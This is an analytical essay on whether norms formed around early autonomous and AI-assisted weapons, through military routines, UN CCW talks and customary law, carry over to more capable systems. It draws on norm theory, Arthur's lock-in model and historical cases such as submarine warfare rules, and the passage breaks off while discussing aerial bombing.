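# Do early military AI deployments set the norms for later, more capable systems?

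## Early military AI systems and what it means for a norm to lock in

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations discuss these weapons as "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Weapons that fit the definition have been in service for decades. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list missiles that home in on radar signals, systems that intercept incoming missiles, and landmines. The US Department of Defense definition, which they treat as standard, also covers weapons whose operator can override them.

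An early military AI system is a fielded weapon or decision aid with limited autonomous functions, mostly rule-based or narrow. "Early" refers to capability, not age, so a target-listing program written in 2023 counts, as does a naval gun from the 1970s. Armed forces have built habits, rules and expectations around these systems, and the question is whether those bind what states do with far more capable ones.

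A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can stop an attack. In practice, if the person does nothing, the weapon fires only when that person is on the loop.

### Four families of early system

Air defence guns and missiles are among the oldest and most widespread military AI systems. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces their automation to the 1960s, when militaries feared that existing defences could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Ship-mounted systems such as the American Phalanx gun can track and target fully automatically. The operator of the French Crotale missile system is on the loop, with limited time to override the software's choice. In air defence systems generally, a person in or on the loop often has only a couple of seconds to decide. In a 2017 survey cited by Bode,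 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that 89 states operated such systems.

Remotely piloted armed drones automate much less. The aircraft can hold a course or circle by itself, but a crew on the ground watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon. Because a person controls every strike, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon by the definition above. It still belongs among the early systems because it made killing from an uncrewed aircraft ordinary. Bode and Huelss (2017) cite drones' central place in US security policy as evidence that practice shapes norms.

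A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area, then dives into a target and explodes. Militaries have developed them since the 1980s, and at least 15 now field them. An early model, the Harpy, dives on radar transmitters without anyone approving the attack. Newer models can identify, track and select other kinds of target. Most manufacturers say a person approves or supervises the attacks, though Bode finds that many of these weapons appear to have a latent ability to attack without one. The person who launches the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit. The anti-personnel models that Bode and a colleague examined can stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

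Targeting aids, which militaries call decision-support systems, are programs that help people find, rank or choose targets but do not fire weapons themselves. They search large datasets for patterns and suggest targets or courses of action, and a person then decides. Bode warns that people under pressure tend to trust such output over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias, and that faster output leaves them less time to think. Public reporting covers only a few cases, chiefly the American Project Maven and programs in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

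A drone crew that has watched a house for two days and an analyst approving the fortieth name on a list that morning both count as humans in the loop. The label identifies who gives the final approval but reveals very little about how much that person decided, which is why Bode argues that keeping someone in or on the loop does not by itself ensure the quality of human control.

### Norms, written and unwritten

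A norm is a shared standard of appropriate conduct. Some norms are written in treaties, which bind the states that join them, or in non-binding texts such as political declarations. Others exist only as expectations. Bode calls these social norms and describes them as often implicit and seldom discussed in public. They include procedural norms, the standards of what works or is normal inside an organisation.

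Human control over the use of force is a norm of both kinds. States have endorsed some version of it in several international texts, including the guiding principles they adopted at the UN in 2019 and a US-led political declaration of 2023. They have not settled how much control is enough. Bode claims that this has been decided through practice for decades, without anyone intending it, and that a reduced human role has come to be accepted as appropriate.

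A military practice may reflect a norm, but conduct alone cannot prove it. A navy that gives its operators three seconds to act may believe that this is the proper amount of time, or it may regret the limit but see no alternative. Only the first is a norm, but both look the same to an outside observer. Further evidence is needed, such as a manual that presents the practice as correct, an official who defends it, or other states that accept it without protest.

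### How the CCW works

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) is the main forum for turning expectations about autonomous weapons into written rules. It is part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Almost all of the convention's weapons rules are in attached protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The parties review the convention and its protocols every five years.

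Any party may propose a new protocol. Under Article 8, states adopt it "in the same manner as this Convention", and since they adopted the convention by consensus, a new protocol needs consensus too. In UN disarmament talks, consensus requires less than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that consensus exists when no state formally objects. A government can dislike much of a text, record its reservations and still let it pass, but one government can also block a text that all the others support.

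Lesser decisions may not all need consensus, though delegates usually assume they do. Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute, writing for Disarmament Insight (2011), pointed out that the word "consensus" appears neither in Article 8 nor in the conference's rules of procedure. By his account, opponents of a strict consensus rule let the convention pass by consensus in 1980 because they had few objections to its terms, but they reserved their position for the future. Later delegates came to treat consensus as the only permissible method, a reading Caughley called mistaken.

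A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, handles the drafting on autonomous weapons. It has met since 2017 and also works by consensus. In September 2026 it agreed a set of elements for a possible instrument, including a requirement of human judgement and control in the use of such weapons (campaigners prefer "meaningful human control"). The parties met in November to decide what to do with those elements. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the 128 parties from authorising treaty negotiations, although campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The parties gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, whose legal status remains undecided. In *Russia and the United States block legal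 rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the last night, Løvold (2026) writes that "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" by half past three in the morning because Russia would not accept the stronger verb.

Under the consensus rule, early practice faces little competition from binding rules while states cannot agree on a text. Wording that states do agree on tends to return in later talks. Ebo and Prizeman describe how diplomats treat consensus outcomes as "agreed language" and reuse it without renegotiating it, though governments have disowned formulas they once accepted, most visibly on nuclear weapons. States can also negotiate outside the consensus rule. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions made their treaties outside the CCW, but those treaties bind only the states that join.

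### Influence, persistence and lock-in

"Early deployments set later norms" can mean at least three things, and people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another. To separate these meanings, suppose a navy decides that an officer with four seconds to press a stop button has enough control over a gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

Influence means that the early practice affects later rules. If officials writing rules for an armed ground robot borrow the four-second standard because the navy already uses it, the navy's practice has influenced them. Showing this takes a traceable link, such as a copied clause or a delegate who cites the precedent, and not just a resemblance between the rules. Influence may be slight, and the next government may undo it.

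Persistence means that a practice outlasts its original reasons. The four seconds came from the speed of the missile. A robot guarding a depot against people on foot faces no such limit, so if its supervisor still gets four seconds, the standard has persisted. Evidence of persistence has to show both what the original reason was and that it no longer applies.

Lock-in occurs when an early practice persists because changing it has become too difficult or expensive, even where people would now prefer a different one. Suppose a defence ministry would now like a full minute for review, but its software, crew training, contracts and allies' equipment are all designed around four seconds, so it keeps the four-second limit. Showing lock-in requires evidence that somebody wanted the change and that an identifiable difficulty or expense stopped them. Without that evidence, the practice may have lasted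 only because people were content with it or had not thought about it.

Whether a norm has locked in depends on who would prefer a different one. The CCW's habit of working by consensus is a useful test case, even though it concerns procedure and not weapons. The way states adopted the 1980 text clearly influenced later meetings, and the habit has clearly outlasted the reason Caughley gives for it, that the parties had little to quarrel over. Lock-in is harder to establish, because states disagree about whether the arrangement should change. Mexico has complained at the UN that consensus in disarmament bodies works as a veto for a few states. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the CCW was the best possible platform for the issue, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. When the governments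 whose consent is needed are happy with a rule, it persists because it suits them, and not because it is difficult to change. Calling that lock-in would hide a political disagreement. The term fits best where those with the power to change a practice would themselves prefer another.

### Rival explanations

Early and late practice may match closely for reasons unrelated to precedent, the most obvious being military advantage. Missiles were too fast for human crews in the 1970s, and large groups of drones may be too fast for them now. If so, militaries would automate their defenses against drones even if nobody had ever automated defenses against missiles. Researchers can test whether precedent matters by comparing armed forces that face similar threats but formed different early habits, or by looking for a practice that continues where it brings no advantage.

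The influence of norms is not always easy to separate from military advantage. Bode and Huelss argue that militaries already judge their tools by efficiency, so a weapon that reacts faster scores well on existing procedural norms and is more likely to be deployed. On their account, advantage is part of how the norm works. Proof that a weapon is useful therefore does not refute their account, but neither does it support it over the simpler explanation that militaries adopt weapons because they are useful.

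States also learn and revise their policies. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that no existing weapon met. By 2022, as Lundgren and Wood record, it had replaced that document with one that takes a softer position. If such revisions are common and easy, early practice may influence later rules without locking them in. Stronger evidence of lock-in would be cases in which people recognised a failure, had time to act on it, and kept the practice anyway.

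Histories mostly record the precedents that lasted, while those that armies dropped after a few years leave little trace. Anyone who traces a present rule backwards will nearly always find a precedent for it. To avoid this bias, researchers can start from early practices, including those that failed, and follow them forward. This is difficult with weapons because much of the record is secret, so researchers such as Bode have to rely on open sources.

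### When a rule for a simple machine meets a capable one

This matters more because later weapons are not just faster versions of the old ones. The rule that a person must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it is fairly easy to follow with a ship's defensive gun. The gun fires at fast objects heading for the ship, usually over open water and for a short time, so an officer can settle most of what the law requires when switching it on.

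The same words could also govern a machine that searches a town for hours, chooses among people and vehicles, and changes its plan as it goes. They would secure far less human judgement there than they did on the ship, because the questions of who is a civilian and how much harm is acceptable would arise during the mission, perhaps many times, and the supervisor may be watching several machines at once. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons likely will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

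A definition can extend a permission from early systems to later, more capable ones. The American definition of autonomous weapons covers both purely mechanical devices and the most sophisticated AI, so a rule written with the former in mind applies on its face to the latter. The 2017 British definition had the opposite fault of excluding existing weapons. Lundgren and Wood recommend a broad base definition, with refinements for particular types of weapon. They want it to be "time-neutral", meaning that it isn't drafted to ensure that the weapons already exist or that they don't. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN expert group, said that its 2026 characterisation of these weapons is meant to "withstand the test of time". If a definition is wrong, durable wording makes the error last longer.

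Lock-in could also preserve restrictions on autonomous weapons after the reasons for them have gone. Some advocates expect these weapons to comply with the law better than frightened or angry soldiers do, though Bode and Huelss called this advantage hypothetical in 2017. If it became real, keeping a requirement that a person approve every attack, written for less capable machines, could lead to civilian deaths.

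## Theories of how weapons practice becomes a norm

One gun crew's routine becomes a norm only if something spreads it to other weapons and other armed forces, and scholars disagree about what does. Some point to habits inside military organisations, others to campaigners who persuade governments. Economists have a model in which a practice survives because many people already use it, and lawyers have a test for when the conduct of states becomes binding.

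### How routines fill in principles

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, distinguish procedural norms from fundamental norms, which concern what is morally or legally right, such as human rights or the limits on when a state may use force. An army's procedural norms include efficiency, obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy. Scholars had mostly studied fundamental norms and assumed that procedures merely put them into effect. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can also shape fundamental norms.

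In these theories, the people who develop, test and operate a weapon settle on ways of handling it, mostly for practical reasons. For instance, commanders may remove a remote operator from one step because the radio link is slow and an enemy can jam it. With repetition, the arrangement becomes ordinary. As it spreads, it becomes a procedural norm, which newcomers learn as the right way to operate that kind of weapon.

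The public principles stay vague. A 2012 US directive required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Somebody has to decide what "appropriate" means for an actual weapon, and the most readily available answer is whatever crews already do, so existing practice comes to define the principle. A government can then sincerely endorse human control while meaning the amount of control its existing weapons allow.

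Practice can also produce a new public standard instead of adding detail to an existing one. Bode and Huelss give the example of armed drones. Sparing a country's own soldiers began as a military convenience, and governments then offered it to the public as a reason to regard drone strikes as legitimate.

Few people object as procedures become norms, because procedures attract little ethical argument. The political scientist Antje Wiener ranks norms from broad fundamental ones down to standardised procedures, which are the most specific and the least contested. Bode and Huelss suspect that procedural norms are more powerful because they receive little scrutiny.

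*Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force* (Huelss 2019) describes how what is normal comes to be treated as proper, and gives an example from surveillance. An American program called SKYNET searched data on 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan for unusual patterns, to inform targeted killings. It picked out Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a possible member of al-Qaeda because of trips and phone calls he made for his investigative work. The law of armed conflict permits attacks only on legitimate targets. If commanders rely on such a program, a statistical comparison with everybody else's behaviour helps to decide who looks like a legitimate target, and no legislature has debated where to set the threshold for unusual behaviour.

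The example makes the mechanism easier to picture, but Huelss does not show officials defending the threshold as correct, and without that it is hard to call the threshold a norm. Huelss also infers an accepted level of human control from a 2003 accident without showing that officials defended that level as correct. In that accident, an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British jet and escaped blame because they had followed procedure.

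Bode and Huelss present their article as an outline of a research programme and do not trace any routine through to a later rule. They also concede that some procedural norms work against autonomy. Armed forces depend on control, many officers dislike handing attack decisions to software, and the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programs after spending heavily on them.

This honesty creates a difficulty for the theory, because the norm of efficiency would explain armed forces adopting more autonomy and the norm of control would explain their refusal equally well. Bode and Huelss do judge that current development points towards autonomous weapons and a lower threshold for using force, but they base this on trends, not on the theory, which doesn't predict which procedural norm will win.

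### Where practice meets public debate

In a later article, *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) distinguishes norms that form in practice, out of public view, from norms that form in public debate. She traces how participants in the UN talks responded to one norm that formed in practice, the acceptance of a reduced human role. They ignored it, distanced themselves from it or acknowledged it with approval, but did not scrutinise it.

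These responses have different consequences for later weapons. A delegate who treats autonomous weapons as a future problem has no reason to examine a gun from the 1970s, and one who declares air defence outside the subject excludes it from discussion. In both cases the old practice survives, but nobody extends it to anything new. A delegate who cites the same gun as a model of responsible human control offers a standard that the next drafter can borrow. Only this kind of approval is direct evidence of influence, as the previous section used the term. Ignoring a practice may help it persist, but may also leave it with no effect on the new rules.

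### Norms made by persuasion

Bode and Huelss set out to correct the account in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In that account, norms begin with "norm entrepreneurs", people who hold strong views about proper conduct and work to spread them. One example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and went on to help found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war.

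Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle of norms. Advocates, whom they call "norm entrepreneurs", first persuade some states to adopt the norm. Once enough have done so, the norm "cascades" to other governments, which join because they feel pressure to conform, want international legitimacy or care about their own standing. In the end people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it, though many norms never reach this stage.

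Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls Convention, twenty states had given women the vote, none without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, some without any domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate from such cases that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. They add that some states matter more than others, particularly those whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose.

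Autonomous weapons show why that qualification is needed. A rule on them would miss much of its purpose if it left out opponents such as the United States and Russia. Campaigners count 98 states, about half of the world's total, as at least open to negotiating a binding instrument. By numbers alone, a cascade might already be under way, although being open to negotiations is much weaker than adopting a norm.

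Bode and Huelss object that this kind of research starts too late in the process. Comprehensive rules against chemical and nuclear weapons came only after armies had used them in the world wars. Scholars have studied the later public debates much more closely than the earlier process by which some uses came to seem acceptable.

Finnemore and Sikkink also disagree with Bode and Huelss about evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink insist on identifying a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so they look for justifications. For example, a government that explains why it must keep landmines in Korea reveals that it knows others disapprove. Bode and Huelss reject the assumption that a norm exists independently of behaviour, because they think norms come from practice. This lets them study secretive organisations that seldom justify themselves in public, but it risks circular reasoning,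 in which a researcher infers a norm from a routine and then uses the norm to explain the routine.

*Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* combines the two approaches into one account of change. Finnemore and Sikkink write that a new norm always has to compete with existing norms. Early military practice could supply the existing standard, which campaigners would then have to dislodge. This would make some later rules harder, but not impossible, to achieve.

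### Why an inferior practice can survive

None of this explains why an organisation would keep a practice that its own members have come to think inferior. The economist W. Brian Arthur described a mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He imagined people choosing, one after another, between two technologies that both become more useful as more people adopt them. In simplified form, an adopter gains

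a + r·n

where *a* is the option's own merit, *n* is the number of existing users and *r* is the gain that each of those users adds. Arthur gave his adopters different tastes and let them arrive in random order, so that one technology might by luck pick up a run of early users. Once its lead is large enough, the *r·n* term outweighs the tastes of people who would otherwise have preferred the rival, and everyone who arrives afterwards chooses the leader. Accidents at the start can decide the outcome, and the winner need not be the better technology.

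In an invented case, ten navies give the officer supervising a defensive gun four seconds to stop it. This practice has a merit of 4, and each existing user adds 0.5, so an eleventh navy that adopts it gains 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. A new practice with a longer review has a merit of 7 but no users yet, so adopting it gains only 7. The eleventh navy picks the four-second practice even though it considers the longer review better in itself. It would adopt the new practice only if that practice's merit exceeded 9, and each further navy that joins the old one raises this threshold by 0.5.

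All the navies might still gain by changing together. If the ten existing users moved to the longer review, the eleventh would gain 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 12 by joining them, compared with the 9 it would gain from the current practice. They do not all have to switch at once. If *k* of the ten have switched, the new practice yields 7 + 0.5*k* and the old one yields 4 + 0.5(10 − *k*). Both yield 8 when two navies have switched. After a third switches, the new practice yields 8.5 and the old one 7.5, so the others have reason to follow.

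Arthur's model therefore suggests why a norm might tip, which Finnemore and Sikkink say research had not yet explained. (Three in ten is close to their one-third only by coincidence, because the example's numbers are invented.) The model also suggests that an international agreement could let navies move together, since each may be waiting for the others.

In armed forces, *n* is the number of units, services and allies that already use a practice. Several things contribute to *r*. Training costs less per person when many crews take the same course, and an officer who moves to another ship does not have to relearn the job. Maintenance contracts get cheaper with volume. Allied standards may matter most, because ships that share target data during an attack need compatible equipment and compatible ideas about who may fire.

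*r* can also be negative, meaning that each additional user makes a system less valuable. An enemy has more reason to study a system that twenty countries use than one that only two use, so popularity can make a weapon easier to defeat. When *r* is zero or negative, early chance events do not lock in any system.

Arthur's mechanism could also lock in the machines far more firmly than the restraints on their use. Bode and Huelss observe that many existing weapons are arguably only a software update away from greater autonomy. If so, a requirement that a person approve each shot may be little more than a setting, while launchers and data links may be hard to replace. The equipment would not protect that requirement, though training and doctrine still would.

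Researchers would have to estimate real values for *r* from data such as training budgets, contract terms and the cost of leaving an allied standard. Without such estimates, the model shows that lock-in is possible and what it would look like, but not that it has happened.

### When practice becomes law

International lawyers have a stricter test for custom, which the Statute of the International Court of Justice describes as "evidence of a general practice accepted as law". States must behave in a broadly consistent way and believe that the law requires or allows what they do, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. A state that flies armed drones because they are cheap contributes to the practice, but its reason is not evidence that it holds this belief. Where both elements exist, the resulting rule binds states generally, including those that never signed a treaty on the subject.

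Bode and Huelss conclude that drone warfare has not passed this test, because the practice is not dense enough and the legal belief is missing. A general practice could hardly have formed when so few states have the most advanced systems. They think drone use has nonetheless created a status quo that is hard to challenge.

Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, separates the legal order from a wider normative order, meaning everything that states treat as acceptable. Lawyers count "state practice" as evidence of customary law, while sociologists use "practices" for any patterned way of doing things, including routines that an armed force never announces. The law on the use of force leaves much open to interpretation, and Bode argues that such routines can settle what seems normal where the law is open. States can then come to accept a wider range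 of conduct without any change to the legal text.

Much of the evidence on acceptance is silence, because states rarely comment on the inner workings of each other's weapons. A silent government may agree, but it may also be unaware, indifferent or reluctant to annoy an ally. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, a failure to react can count as acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The first condition often fails for autonomous functions, because outsiders cannot see how much the software decides. Finnemore and Sikkink add that a norm everyone has absorbed also provokes no reaction, so silence can occur when a norm is very strong as well as when there is none.

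### Weapons already in use and the prospects for a ban

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) defined an autonomous weapon as one that can independently select and engage targets, using information it gathers and constraints that people program in advance. By that definition, many countries already had such weapons, including naval defence guns, the Harpy and sea mines that release a torpedo at a passing ship. States were using them "with little to no critique". She concluded from this lack of criticism that autonomous weapons as a class could not be inherently unlawful and that states were unlikely to ban them.

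Crootof makes a good argument that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as a class, because some of them have lawful uses. Some attack only radars or incoming missiles, and a commander can use them where there are few or no civilians. The lack of criticism of these weapons adds less support than she supposes. By her own account, almost everybody on both sides of the debate believed that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so their silence about naval guns cannot have been acceptance of autonomous weapons.

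She bases her prediction about a ban on a comparison with earlier attempts to prohibit weapons. She lists eight features that make a ban more likely to succeed. Three concern the weapon itself: it causes needless suffering, it is inherently indiscriminate, or it is not very effective. The other five are that armies have another way to do the same job, the ban is clear and narrow, related rules already exist, the public cares, and enough states are committed.

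Of the eight factors, only public campaigning favoured a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015. Existing use counted against a ban because it had caused no public outcry and had shown that the weapons work and have no good substitute for some tasks, such as reacting faster than a person can. Crootof does not think that effective weapons always escape prohibition, and she names chemical weapons as a counterexample.

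The definition creates another obstacle. States may sign a ban that covers only machines that reason as people do, but it would not restrict existing weapons or their near successors. They will refuse to join a ban that covers what navies already own. Exempting existing defensive weapons would attract more members, though Crootof thinks it would defeat much of what campaigners want. The exemption would also be a clear case of early practice shaping a later rule, since it would allow weapons because states already have them.

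The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* presents the opposite view, that only "precursor systems" and demonstrators exist, so states can still prevent autonomous weapons before they arrive. Much of this dispute is about how to define autonomous weapons. Under the definition used here, Crootof is right, because weapons that select and attack targets by themselves already exist. But this does not show that states would cling equally hard to capabilities they have not yet acquired. Campaigners and Crootof agree that many countries would be reluctant to give up the technology once they had it, as Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic warned in 2014.

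Crootof thought that early use had left some questions open. She argued that without deliberate rule-making, international law develops from what states have already done, so it would end up describing whatever uses the technology allowed. She recommended a framework treaty with later protocols, and warned that the "window of opportunity is closing".

As she expected, no ban has followed in the eleven years since, although the consensus rule in the UN talks would be enough to explain that. She argues that states keep these weapons because they are useful and hard to replace. A state that had never used them would have the same reason to want them, so this would not be lock-in even if she is right.

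### Is modern AI too different for old norms to carry over?

All of these mechanisms depend on people treating the later weapon as the same sort of thing as the earlier one, which may be a mistake. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that weapons built on modern machine learning need their own rules. The older Harpy behaves predictably because its tracking functions are simple. A learned model can be opaque even to experts, and its performance can drift after deployment. It can also fail in surroundings that differ from its training data in ways a person would think irrelevant. The paper's example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

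They would apply stricter oversight to any military system that needs machine learning to work, carries risks of this kind because of it, and contributes to decisions or advice on using lethal force. These criteria apply whether or not a person supervises the system, so they cover targeting aids as well as weapons that fire by themselves.

This is a strong case that old norms *should not* carry over, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues also supply evidence that they *will*. They report that the most common view in defence policy is that AI weapons are a natural extension of conventional automation and that existing frameworks such as the US directive are sufficient. They also describe certification procedures as rooted in conventional systems. Officials have apparently carried the old standards over despite the technical differences. If the differences are as serious as the paper argues, they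 make the carry-over more dangerous but do not prevent it.

The objection is more persuasive where an old routine stops working. Testers can certify a fixed program once and rely on the result for years, but they cannot do that with a model that engineers keep retraining, because each version may behave differently. The US directive calls for a review after updates, but according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues it does not define which updates are substantial enough to require one. Armed forces will have to invent a new routine, which may draw little on their experience with naval guns.

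Bode and Huelss use remotely piloted drones as their main example of a weapon that set a precedent, but they also describe autonomous weapons as qualitatively different from drones, because a machine might make the decision to kill. They justify using the example by placing both on a single path of increasing autonomy. That is reasonable if officials also see the two as part of one path, which researchers would need to establish from documents and interviews, not from the technology itself.

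### Observations that would separate the theories

Suppose again that an army gives the supervisor of a ground robot the navy's four seconds, but this time the robot has learned targeting software. Every theory described here is consistent with this. To choose between them, researchers would need to know how the army arrived at the number and what would make the army change it.

If Bode and Huelss are right, the four seconds should appear in manuals and training courses before any public rule, and the rule's drafters should have taken the figure from those sources. Countries that never operated automated naval guns can be expected to interpret "human control" differently, because they have no such routine to base their interpretation on. If those countries arrive at four seconds independently, the routine probably mattered less than a shared pressure, such as the speed of the threat.

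If Finnemore and Sikkink's account is right, change would follow campaigning. Governments would adopt a longer review after influential states do, even where it brings them no military benefit, and those that refuse would start to explain why. The strongest evidence would be a navy that gave up the four-second rule under this kind of pressure after using it for decades, because that would show that persuasion can change a long-standing practice.

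Evidence of lock-in would be an officer asking for more review time and being refused because of the cost. Arthur's model also implies that change should come in bursts, when a fleet retires or an alliance adopts a new standard, because the advantage of having many other users then disappears. If the army keeps the four-second review after replacing all its equipment and courses, some other mechanism explains it. If the army lengthens the review as soon as it faces slower targets, military need was probably the reason for the short review.

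The legal theory depends on the reasons governments give each other. A state that publicly claims a right to use four-second supervision invites other states to agree or protest, and their answers are evidence about custom. If it says only that the robot works well, lawyers can infer very little from other states' silence.

The clearest test of the discontinuity objection would hold the weapon constant. When a military replaces the rule-based software in an existing launcher with a learned model, the crew, mission and hardware may all stay the same. If officials keep the old tests and time limit, the norm has carried over despite the new technology. If they rewrite both because the new software fails in unfamiliar ways, experience with the earlier system did not constrain them.

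## Historical comparison with submarines, bombing, landmines and laser weapons

Nobody can yet follow an autonomous weapon from its first use through several generations of improvement, but historians can do this for submarines, bombers, anti-personnel mines and lasers. These weapons differ greatly in whether early practices and agreements still governed people's conduct once the weapon had improved.

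### Submarines and the duty to rescue crews

Submarines were first used in combat in the American Civil War but made little difference. Russia proposed banning them at the Hague peace conference of 1899, but the other delegates were divided and the proposal failed. As Scharre and Lamberth recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), many people at the time expected submarines to be useful only for guarding coasts.

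Submarines later broke a rule that was older than they were. Under prize law, the customary law on capturing ships at sea, a warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but before sinking a merchant ship it had to stop the ship, search it for contraband and get the crew to safety. Surface warships could do this, but a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the people it was supposed to rescue.

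German submarine crews nonetheless kept to the rule in the first months of the First World War, firing warning shots, searching ships and seeing to the safety of those on board. Britain meanwhile armed its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on submarines that chased them and to ram those on the surface. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone. It then alternated between attacks and restraint, partly under American pressure, until it announced unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917.

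After the war, diplomats restated the old rule instead of adapting it to submarines. The 1922 Washington text, which the National Library of New Zealand reproduces, required a submarine to leave a merchant ship alone if it could not capture it by the rules. That treaty never took effect, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 repeated the duty. Under its Article 22, lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. A protocol of 1936 opened the rule to every state. It is still in force, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), an entry in a Swedish legal database, lists 53 parties. The number of parties was a poor guide to the rule's strength, because some were landlocked, including Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia, which joined in 1937 according to the UK government's *UK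 Depositary Status List*.

Some naval writers saw the difficulty. A 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute works through an encounter in which a submarine approaches underwater and has only a few minutes to order the ship to stop. Even if the merchant captain obeys and allows a search, there is nowhere safe to put the crew, so the submarine is not permitted to sink the ship.

When war began in September 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the 1936 rule because he hoped to avoid a wider conflict with Britain and America. On the first evening of the war with Britain, the captain of U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, blames the captain's training. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had revived the First World War doctrine of attacking trade and taught his captains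 not to miss opportunities. They had received so little training in sparing merchant ships that they needed instructions on the procedure on the eve of war.

Legro contrasts this with a British encounter that December. The submarine *Salmon* met the German liner *Bremen*, which was serving as a troopship and therefore a lawful target. The British captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop rather than attacking it, but a German aircraft drove him off. The Royal Navy had not trained its submariners to attack trade.

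This case is good evidence for the mechanism Bode and Huelss describe, in which routines inside an organisation outweigh public principles. It even came close to lock-in, because the head of government wanted restraint and his navy's training worked against it. But the evidence rests heavily on one captain's decision, and the disagreement between the government and its navy did not last. By 17 October 1939, German submarines had orders to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.

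The American navy is harder for Legro to explain. By his own account, it had neglected the submarine between the wars, and in 1922 an American advisory committee had declared that the country would never want unlimited submarine warfare. Admiral Harold Stark ordered it within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Holwitt's history of the decision, describes the order as a reversal of a founding principle of American foreign policy. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Holwitt rejects the usual view that the navy acted only because of Pearl Harbor. The American navy adopted the German practice without having the German habit, so the habit cannot have been necessary.

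The judges at Nuremberg then had to decide how these practices had affected the law. Their judgment on Dönitz, reproduced by the French history site PHDN, did not hold him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, because these ships reported submarines' positions and had orders to ram them. It found that he had broken the 1936 rule by having neutral ships sunk without warning in declared zones and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. The judges reasoned that states knew both sides had used such zones in the First World War when they wrote the rule, yet made no exception for them. They also held that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship pass.

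The judges did not base any of Dönitz's sentence on these breaches. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The rule was still law, but wartime practice had removed the penalty for breaking it.

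### Bombing from the air

Diplomats regulated aerial bombing before anyone could do it well. In 1899 they banned dropping projectiles from balloons, but only for five years, because they expected steerable balloons to make bombing more accurate soon. France, Germany and Italy, which were making progress in aviation, opposed renewing the ban in 1907. The conference instead extended an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover bombardment "by whatever means". An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. Germany's 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain in the First World War killed about 1,400 people.

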